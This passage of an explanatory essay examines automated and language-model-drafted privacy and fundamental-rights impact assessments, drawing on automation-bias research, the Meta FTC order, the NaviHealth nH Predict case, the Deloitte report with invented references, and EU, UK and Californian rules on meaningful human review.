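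Before Meta introduces any new or modified product, it must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users receive sufficient notice. It must also record whether the review led to approval, conditional approval or rejection. If the product presents a "material risk" to users' information, Meta must write a fuller report that lists any known safeguards it chose not to use and explains why. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products directed to minors, and products that involve health, financial or biometric information.

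The part of the order that sets out these duties does not state that a person must carry out the review. It also requires the company to adjust its privacy programme in light of "new or more efficient" methods of controlling risk, which gives Meta an argument for automation. But the fact sheet lists conducting privacy reviews among the responsibilities of compliance officers and other senior staff. The FTC or a court would have to decide whether an instant decision based on a questionnaire counts as assessing the risks.

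The order also requires Meta to send an independent, FTC-approved assessor a list of all its privacy decisions every quarter. The assessor evaluates the programme every two years for 20 years and may not rely primarily on what management says. The assessor could therefore examine a sample of automatically cleared products.

The public can see much less. The FTC released the first assessment, by the consultancy Protiviti (2021), only in redacted form, and Meta has asked the agency to keep details of its privacy programme confidential for commercial reasons. The order also covers only users' information, so a feature that kept teenagers awake at night could meet all its requirements if it handled their data properly.

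The public part of Protiviti's findings is another reason not to idealise the earlier process. The assessor found that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but "substantial additional work" was necessary. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* (2023) described the gaps as a substantial risk to the public. Its published version redacts the findings on privacy reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers had missed risks, worked too slowly or failed to keep records.

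In the same document, the FTC proposed a much stricter rule, under which Meta could not release any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The commission rejected several of Meta's objections in January 2025 (Ferguson, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Meta also went to court, and an appeals court revived its challenge that May (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026, the US government was still defending the FTC's power to reopen the order (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). The FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists a final brief in May 2026 and no ruling by the end of June.

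### Other outside checks

According to Meta's internal announcement, decisions about products and user data in the European Union would remain with the company's European headquarters in Ireland. Allyn and Bond infer that this could partly shield European users from the change, and they point to the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. But the announcement only establishes who is in charge, so the Irish office could still use automated tools.

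The European Commission has since made a preliminary finding that Meta did not properly assess how likely and how severe the harm from scam advertisements was, according to ČT24's Czech news report *Meta podle Bruselu nebrání uživatele před podvodnými reklamami*. Meta can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The finding concerns the risks of whole platforms under the Digital Services Act and doesn't show that automated product reviews caused the problem. Unlike an internal review, though, the Commission's process involves an outside authority that can reject Meta's assessment and impose consequences.

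In August 2026, a US court approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harms to young users, though Meta denied the allegations. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), an independent auditor will evaluate the youth safety measures Meta agreed to take, such as default time limits, and publish summaries. The auditor adds outside scrutiny in an area the FTC order leaves out, but will check those measures rather than every product that Meta's system clears.

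Protti describes a broader shift across the industry but names no other company with a similar system, so readers can't use his account to compare Meta's results with a competitor's.

### Why the routing rule matters as much as the reviewer

A routing rule determines which cases go to a person. The numerical example below illustrates its effect. All the rates except the 90% are invented, because Meta has not published its own.

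Suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and clears 27,000 of them automatically. If 1% of those clearances are wrong, 270 products with a serious problem reach users without a human review. If Meta then audits a random 2% of the clearances, or 540 cases, the sample would contain about five of the 270 errors. About 265 would remain undiscovered even if the auditors caught every error in the sample.

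An audit of this size can still reveal a recurring fault. If one badly written rule caused 100 of the errors, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and Meta could then correct the rule and look for the rest. A problem that occurs in only one product, as the nearby-friends problem might, has a 2% chance of being sampled.

Suppose the 3,000 cases sent to people include another 330 with serious problems, and the reviewers catch 80% of these. The table compares two ways to improve the result. In the last row, a better routing rule sends half of the 270 missed cases to people in place of 135 harmless ones, so the reviewers' workload stays the same.

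| Arrangement | Problem cases sent to people | Caught | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 330 | 264 | 336 |
| Perfect reviewers, same routing | 330 | 330 | 270 |
| Same reviewers, better routing | 465 | 372 | 228 |

The share of problems caught equals the share sent to people multiplied by the share those people notice. At the starting rates, this is 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 0.55, because they can't catch problems that aren't sent to them. With other rates, better reviewers could help more than better routing, but the routing rule always limits the share they can catch.

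The limit also depends on how Meta arrived at 90%. If Meta forecast the figure from how many changes turned out to be minor, the rule can be based on risk. If the figure is a target, Meta has decided how many cases people will review before knowing how many need human review.

Each kind of routing rule can miss risks. A rule that relies on the team's request fails when the team doesn't recognise a risk or is in a hurry. A rule based on new risks works only if a person or program recognises that a risk is new. The nearby-friends feature could pass both tests because it uses old data for a familiar purpose.

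A rule based on subject matter leaves less to the team's judgement. The FTC order, for example, requires a fuller report for any product directed to minors, however safe the team believes it is. Under such a rule, human reviewers get some trivial cases, and a team can still misdescribe its product, but it is easier to establish whether a feature uses location data than whether it is "low-risk".

If the city with the hiring software cleared purchases automatically, it could use a similar rule and have a person review every system that ranks or rejects people, whatever its risk score. The hiring software would then get a human review even if a generous answer about data security had lowered its score.

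## Why reviewers accept what the system wrote

Sending the hiring software to a human reviewer protects applicants only if she might disagree with the file she is given. Psychologists studying aviation in the 1990s found that people often fail to disagree with a computer's advice when they should. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments, and others also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Volunteers with the computer missed events it failed to flag, and did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They also followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and accurate instruments.

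This research made automation bias a distinct subject of study and divided its errors into omission and commission. It did not establish why a particular reviewer accepts a particular mistake. She may be short of time, for example, or afraid of her manager. Extra time will not help if she would lose her job for disagreeing.

### Right and wrong advice from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do with a language model's mistakes. In their first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

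About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot if they wanted, and opened it for a little over half of the puzzles. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some puzzles and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so they did worse with a wrong chatbot answer than with no chatbot. Participants who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Confidence averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and did not fall significantly as people received more wrong answers.

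Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as significant for anyone who manages people. But each puzzle has one right answer, unlike an impact assessment, and many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. The second point may make the experiment more relevant to the city, because a draft that leaves out returning carers also confirms what the personnel officer already thinks if she has never considered them.

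*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less harm. It examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. Their accuracy did not change significantly on the others, although they adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not. The questions may have been so hard that people would have given other wrong answers without help.

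Organisations often refer uncertain cases like these to a person. If the city's software flags a doubtful rating for human review and shows that rating beside the case, the officer may simply give the same rating.

### A finished draft that reads well

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or text one sees and adjust it too little. With assisted drafting, the reviewer starts from a complete assessment. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), a review of research on how people use these tools, describes a study of advertising in which both expert and non-expert writers overrated AI drafts and failed to revise them thoroughly. In another study, a designer said of a suggestion, "I would never design it like that", but accepted it because the system had produced it.

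The personnel officer may likewise improve every paragraph of the city's draft without asking whether it covers the right groups. Two participants in the Privy study tried to prevent this by working out their own ideas before reading the model's. Studies in which people revise too little do not show how much of the problem comes from seeing the draft first and how much from trusting the model or wanting to finish.

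Good prose may also mislead the reviewer. A colleague who writes a clear, specific paragraph about the hiring software has usually had to learn something about it, so readers reasonably treat clear writing as a sign of careful work. A language model can write such a paragraph about software it has no information on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a confident tone, an orderly structure and citations make a model resemble an expert, and that users mistake these features for reliability.

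The argument is plausible, but Shaw and Nave's experiment cannot confirm it. Their chatbot always gave its wrong answers confidently, so they had no hesitant version to compare it with.

### When errors are rare

A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts has some reason to expect nothing wrong in the next. Suppose a proper check takes her two hours. She finds a serious error every ten hours if one draft in five contains one, but only every hundred hours if one in fifty does. Skimming then looks like a sensible use of her time, though the applicants bear the consequences of what she misses.

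Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea in hiring. He paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm, and randomly varied the algorithm's quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Those with the worse algorithm spent more time and effort on the CVs, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and improved as they went along.

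The recruiters were judging candidates, and people reviewing written assessments may behave differently. But the result suggests that if a city replaces its drafting model with a more accurate one, its reviewers may become less careful.

Reliance can also build up with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research, which found that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when a system later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. If he is right, the city's officers could catch mistakes in a two-week trial that they would miss a year later.

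Spatola also found that human expertise influences people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise does. A consultant's name on the city's draft might therefore discourage questions even more than a model's would.

### Too little time or knowledge

Language models speed up writing much more than checking. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, gives the example of a 20-page report that takes seconds to generate and hours to validate. It warns that teams plan around the speed of generation and then run out of time for checking, though it argues this rather than measuring it. If a model lets the city's personnel office produce sixty assessments a year instead of thirty, the office needs twice as many hours of review.

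Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in a second experiment with 485 people. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no time limit. Everyone answered one puzzle without the chatbot. The table gives the share of correct answers. Frequent users are those who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| Situation | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
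| Frequent users, correct advice | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, wrong advice | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Time pressure made people less accurate in every row, but not measurably more willing to accept wrong advice. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% with one. Even with unlimited time, frequent users solved only a fifth of the puzzles on which it misled them. People chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may differ from others in ways that affect these figures. More time would probably help the city's reviewer think better, but she might still defer to the draft.

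Lack of knowledge also makes careful review harder. According to *Ironies of Generative AI*, programmers who check AI-written code sometimes skim it, especially if they are less experienced. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed wrong advice less often if they scored higher on a short reasoning test and more often if they trusted AI more.

Yet experience does not reliably protect people. The expert advertising writers also made few changes to drafts, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for Dell'Acqua's results. An employment lawyer can recognise a misnamed right that a personnel officer would miss, but only if she reads the paragraph closely. *HAIF* predicts that experienced staff will lose some of this skill over months of checking drafts instead of writing them, though it reports no measurements of its own.

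### Why omissions are harder to catch

The officer can find a false statement by checking the claims in the draft. But to notice that the draft leaves out an affected group, she needs a list of affected groups from somewhere else, such as her own memory, another assessment or a conversation with applicants.

Suppose the draft makes forty statements about the software, one of them false, and does not mention carers. An officer who checks twenty at random has a 50% chance of reaching the false one. If she checks all forty, she will reach it. But neither check makes her more likely to notice that carers are missing. Checking all forty may even make her more confident that the draft is complete, because she has confirmed thirty-nine statements and corrected the other.

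The volunteers in the flight simulator had the same difficulty when the computer did not alert them, even though their instruments showed the events. The officer has no instrument that shows missing groups. *Ironies of Generative AI* cites a legal study in which exams written with AI "were more likely to miss hidden issues". A hidden issue in a law exam is like the carers' case, because the facts raise a problem that the question does not mention.

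A long draft can make reviewers more likely to accept it, because someone who has read thirty plausible harms may feel that the list is complete, even if all thirty concern the same few groups.

### When disagreement puts a job at risk

A reviewer may also see the error and accept it anyway. The best-documented example comes from American health insurance, where reviewers decide how long an insurer will pay for a patient's care.

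NaviHealth, a company that the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages nursing-home care for several insurers with an algorithm called nH Predict. According to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, the software uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million patients. It then predicts how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date.

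NaviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom alone. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate when concluding that she had recovered enough. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

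Further human review did not necessarily help. The algorithm predicted that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days in a nursing home, and UnitedHealthcare ended her coverage a few days after that. Ross and Herman report that her family appealed to the insurer and then to an outside review organisation, and lost both times. A judge later ordered full payment, but by then she had spent nearly three months in the nursing home and had a bill of almost $40,000.

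STAT later obtained documents about NaviHealth's targets for its staff. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to another account in the database.

For a stay like Walter's, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four. STAT's *Denied by AI* describes the 1% as an overall target, so it may have applied to an average. If so, a manager could have kept one patient longer, but only by sending others home early.

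UnitedHealth disputes the main accusation. It told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations, which it bases on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In a lawsuit against the company, the *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion and punished those who deviated. The complaint is only one side's account, but it matches what STAT reported from internal documents.

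If the reporting is right, automation bias explains little of what the case managers did. NaviHealth employees told STAT about patients who obviously still needed care, so they had noticed the algorithm's errors, but they lacked the authority to act on them. The target would also have kept the override rate low however often the algorithm was wrong, so a low rate could not have shown that its predictions were accurate.

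It is unclear from the available figures how often nH Predict was wrong. The lawsuit claims that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials based on nH Predict, according to the AI Incident Database, but people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, The Hospitalist reports, so staff would seldom learn of a mistake through an appeal. Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) cites a US Senate subcommittee's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The subcommittee linked the rise to the use of nH Predict, but the timing alone does not prove that the algorithm caused it.

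The city could create a milder version of this pressure, without threatening anyone, by judging the personnel officer on how many assessments she completes each month. Every objection she raises would then count against her. Meta similarly judges product teams on how quickly they launch products.

Rewards and feedback can also encourage scrutiny. In a third experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still followed most of it. Because the rewards and feedback were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The city's officer normally gets neither. A rejected carer does not know that the assessment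 left her out, so she cannot tell the officer.

### Fabricated references in a review of automated penalties

The Deloitte case is closer to an impact assessment. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its welfare-compliance framework, which automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

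Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book outside her field. He had never heard of the book, and it did not exist. Rudge told the Associated Press that he found up to 20 errors. The errors included references to research that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

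In October 2025 the department published a corrected version without the quotation and the false references. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI, through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It confirmed that some references were wrong but did not tell the Associated Press whether the model had invented them. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

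Anyone could have found these errors of commission by looking up the references, yet they passed through both a consultancy and a government department. The public facts do not show who read the footnotes or how much time they had, so we cannot tell which cause was at work. A footnote may be especially easy to accept because it looks like evidence that someone has already checked. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a similar incident, in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

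Both cases became public because the mistakes were easy to prove. If Deloitte's report had also overlooked a group of welfare recipients, checking its references in a library catalogue would not have revealed it. Invented references may therefore be more common among the known failures of AI-assisted reports than among all failures, while overlooked groups go unreported more often.

### When reviewers trust the system too little

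Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls this under-reliance and gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues trace it to causes such as overconfidence, discomfort with automation and memories of past errors. An officer who has caught the model inventing a right might assume its next suggestion, a useful one about carers, is more padding and delete it.

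Some experiments find little over-reliance. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspected images for faults with an AI's help. Wrong advice sometimes reduced their performance, but the researchers found few signs that people had followed it blindly. They suggest that the AI's low reliability may have kept participants alert, which fits Dell'Acqua's finding about weaker algorithms. They also cite research in which people intervened to improve automation and made the overall result worse.

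*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises research in which teams of people and AI often did worse than either working alone, and attributes this to people relying on AI both too much and too little. A high override rate at the city would therefore be no better proof of careful review than a low one. An officer could delete suggestions just to appear careful, which would not protect applicants.

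### Was it box-ticking already?

One could object that language models cannot spoil a process that was already a formality, and *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* gives this objection some support. It reports on interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, conducted in early 2025. Of the 24 who discussed how thorough assessments are, half used a lightweight approach or had seen others use one, and some of them described it as close to box-ticking. Eleven interviewees said organisations rarely or never involve the people whose data they process. Several interviewees said the assessment is usually an afterthought, and one consultant said clients set the finished report aside and forget it.

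The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so these numbers do not show how common each practice is. But the interviewees knew the work well, and many described weaknesses that existed even when no language model was involved.

Automation could still make such a formality worse by hiding how little work went into it. Twelve of the 26 professionals had no explicit criterion for a good assessment, and nine judged quality by whether the document was complete. When an official leaves boxes empty or pastes in paragraphs about another system, a reader can notice the problem. A model fills every box with text about the right system, so the assessment counts as complete even if nobody has thought about it.

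Automation could also remove what little thought goes into an assessment that is treated as a formality. One interviewee said that in 99% of cases an organisation assigns data protection to a single person. To describe the hiring software herself, that person has to ask someone how recruiters use the score, but she may never have that conversation if a model writes the description from the supplier's manual.

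New duties will make it more tempting to accept what the system wrote. One professional spoke of "assessment fatigue" as organisations prepare to add fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) to their existing paperwork. Staff who are tired of assessments would benefit most from a drafting tool, but they may also have less energy than others to check its output.

However, a model's assessments should be compared with the ones organisations actually write. If the city currently copies last year's form, a model's list of harms would probably be an improvement, as the Privy study found for people without privacy expertise. Much depends on what the city does with the time it saves. An official who no longer spends two days writing could spend them talking to applicants whom the software rejected. If her manager gives her four more systems to assess instead, the city will have more assessments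 but know less about the software it uses.

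## What the law counts as meaningful human review

European law will soon require the city to assess its hiring software, and it already limits how far that software may make decisions about applicants without human involvement. Both sets of rules cover human oversight, but mostly oversight by the recruiter who looks at a score. They apply only indirectly to the official who signs a machine-drafted assessment.

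### Who must assess effects on fundamental rights, and when

Public authorities and companies that provide public services need a FRIA only for systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes recruitment and critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, but Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. Banks need a FRIA for credit scoring, and insurers need one for pricing life or health cover, even if they provide no public service. The city therefore needs a FRIA for its hiring software, while a supermarket chain could use the same product without one.

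A supplier might try to keep its software out of the high-risk class by using the Act's "filter" for systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. FRA wants authorities to apply the filter narrowly so that it does not become a loophole. The filter never covers profiling of individuals, which includes scoring applicants. The city cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having recruiters read the scores, either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

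The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the supplier has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

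The returning carer belongs in the third part, and only the city can add her. But Article 27 also lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an earlier assessment or one by the supplier. This saves work, though it means the city's FRIA may lawfully begin as the software supplier's text.

The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date and delayed the rules for recruitment and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027.

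### The official template and its automated tool

The Act itself calls for some automation. Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, to develop a template questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", to simplify compliance.

The template is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and seeks deployers willing to test the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products. The Commission will then turn the template into an automated tool on its AI Act website. It has described this tool only as an easy way to fill in the template, so it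 could be anything from an online form to software that proposes answers.

A compulsory template will have more influence than an optional one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has also drafted a template for DPIAs, but organisations may use their own method instead, as Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* explains. Organisations also have less experience with FRIAs than with DPIAs. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that earlier methods examined one right or a related group of rights, such as data protection or gender equality, while a FRIA presumably has to consider all of them. Many deployers will therefore probably examine only what the template covers.

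Some regulators have already built their own tools. Rijo (October 2026) reported in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority had released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. An official could complete it without learning anything more about who applies for the city's jobs.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to require anyone who performs a FRIA to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. Article 27 does not require this. It places the duty on the deployer as an organisation, and it does not specify who must sign the assessment or restrict the use of a language model to write it.

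### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

The rules on decisions about individuals are older and much more developed. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

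Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations are tempted to add a person for appearance's sake. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies a system's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

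By this standard, the city's software decides alone about everyone below the cut-off, because no recruiter opens those applications. That would still be true if a recruiter clicked "reject all" at the end of each day.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice feared that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because a lender that buys a score cannot explain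 how the agency calculated it.

A recruitment score raises the same question. If the city's recruiters interview whoever ranks in the top fifth, the ranking may already be the decision, even though a recruiter writes the invitations. The judgment does not set how often recruiters' choices must match the ranking for their reliance on it to count as strong, so a court would have to look at how the recruiters actually work.

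In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, and a lower court had accepted that. The appeal judges found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. The staff had worked remotely, and the drivers had no chance to be heard.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar practices, after an association representing more than 170 drivers complained to the French authority, the CNIL. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's software blocked accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the Dutch authority also found that Uber had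 failed to tell drivers about the automation. Uber is appealing and maintains that people are now involved in these decisions.

In both Uber cases, people did nothing or almost nothing, so the cases give a regulator little help in judging a recruiter who opens every application, spends forty seconds on it and agrees with the software each time.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The AI Act addresses that recruiter's situation more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

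Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias is easy to meet. The city could show its recruiters a short film about the bias and record that they had watched it, and they could still accept every score. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

### The British and Californian definitions

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most of the reforms took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer may now let software reject applicants in more circumstances than before, but it must tell them about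 the decision and let them obtain human intervention.

The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and it allows the government to specify by regulation what does or does not qualify. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out the regulator's interpretation. According to Chambers' summary for employers, the person must be actively and genuinely involved, able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change the outcome. A code of practice that courts will have to take into account is not due until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

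California's privacy regulations are more precise. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, according to *FSOR Appendix B* from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. For a decision to fall outside that definition, according to the National Law Review, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

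The four sets of rules overlap a good deal.

| Rules | Competence | Information | Authority | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Competent to change the decision | All the relevant data | Can change the decision | Real influence on the result |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training and an understanding of the system's limits | Enough to interpret the output | Can disregard or reverse the output | Awareness of automation bias |
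| UK Act and the ICO's position | Not defined in the Act | Not defined in the Act | Can change the outcome | Active, genuine involvement before the decision takes effect |
| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | Reviews and analyses the output |

The case managers at NaviHealth would have failed this test for lack of authority, however well they knew their patients.

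Actual use is the hardest part to prove. A regulator can find authority in a job description and competence in a training record, but it needs logs or interviews to learn whether a recruiter thought about an application. None of the four sets of rules gives a minimum time per case, though Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells compliance training, includes time in his own version of the test. Reviewers with enough authority may also lack time. The National Law Review expects California's conditions to push reviews towards relatively senior staff, who are often the busiest.

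Under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's regulations, having a human reviewer can exempt a decision from the strictest rules. Organisations therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer and to spend very little on one. The AI Act has no such exemption, since a high-risk system stays high-risk however many people look at its output.

### The signature on a machine-drafted assessment

When the city's personnel officer signs a FRIA, she approves a document about a system and makes no decision about any applicant. Article 22, the UK Act and California's definition of human involvement all concern decisions about particular people, so they do not apply to her signature even if she never read the draft. Article 14 does not apply either, because the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting paperwork with a general-purpose language model. Nor does it include clearing products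 for release, as Meta's software does. The city must describe in its FRIA how people oversee the hiring software, but it need not say how anyone checked that description.

Other duties apply indirectly to the officer's signature, and the first concerns the DPIA. Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should record in it how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. Suppose a language model drafts the city's DPIA from the supplier's manual, which states that "recruiters make the final decision", and the officer signs it. The DPIA is then wrong about human involvement, which determines whether Article 22 applies. A regulator investigating the returning carer's complaint could compare the DPIA with the software's logs, find that nobody opened her application, and hold the city responsible for both the decision and the assessment.

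The GDPR also requires an organisation carrying out a DPIA to seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. Public authorities must have one. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, which is more protection than most reviewers of assessments have, but it can decline the officer's advice. The organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead if the DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. An organisation that wrongly rates the remaining risk as low avoids this consultation, much as one with a low score in the Canadian tool avoids peer review.

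Courts can examine what an assessment contains as well as whether it exists. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the police force's data protection impact assessment deficient. The force had written it on the mistaken basis that the cameras did not interfere with people's right to privacy, so it had not properly assessed the risks to their rights. The court also found that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court called this understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty under equality law, which it could not delegate.

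*Bridges* did not involve a language model, and the equality duty is specific to British public bodies. But its reasoning would make it hard for such a body to defend an empty assessment by blaming the tool that wrote it. Hennis makes a similar point about suppliers, noting that a contract can make them responsible for documentation and testing but cannot put a person who reviews the output inside the customer's organisation.

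California comes closest to regulating the signature itself. Its regulations require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including automated decisions about jobs, and someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment. A member of the executive management must then declare to the regulator, under penalty of perjury, that the information submitted about these assessments is true. The FTC's order on Meta similarly requires the company's chief executive to certify compliance personally. An executive who swears that an assessment took place has a reason to make sure it did, but the declaration does not cover how much thought went into it. The regulations apply only to businesses, so a Californian city would not have to make this declaration.

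### Who answers for a false or empty assessment

In Europe, the organisation is liable, and the maximum fine is lower for failures further removed from the individual decision. A breach of Article 22 can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a missing or inadequate DPIA, the maximum is half that.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaches of the FRIA duty. Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26 but does not list Article 27, so each member state decides the penalty. Article 99 also covers incorrect or misleading information, but only when an organisation gives it in reply to an authority's request. Article 27 requires deployers to submit the FRIA without being asked, so a deployer that submits a false one may face no fine under that rule. Both the GDPR and the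 AI Act let member states decide how far to fine public bodies, so in some countries the city might risk no fine for either document.

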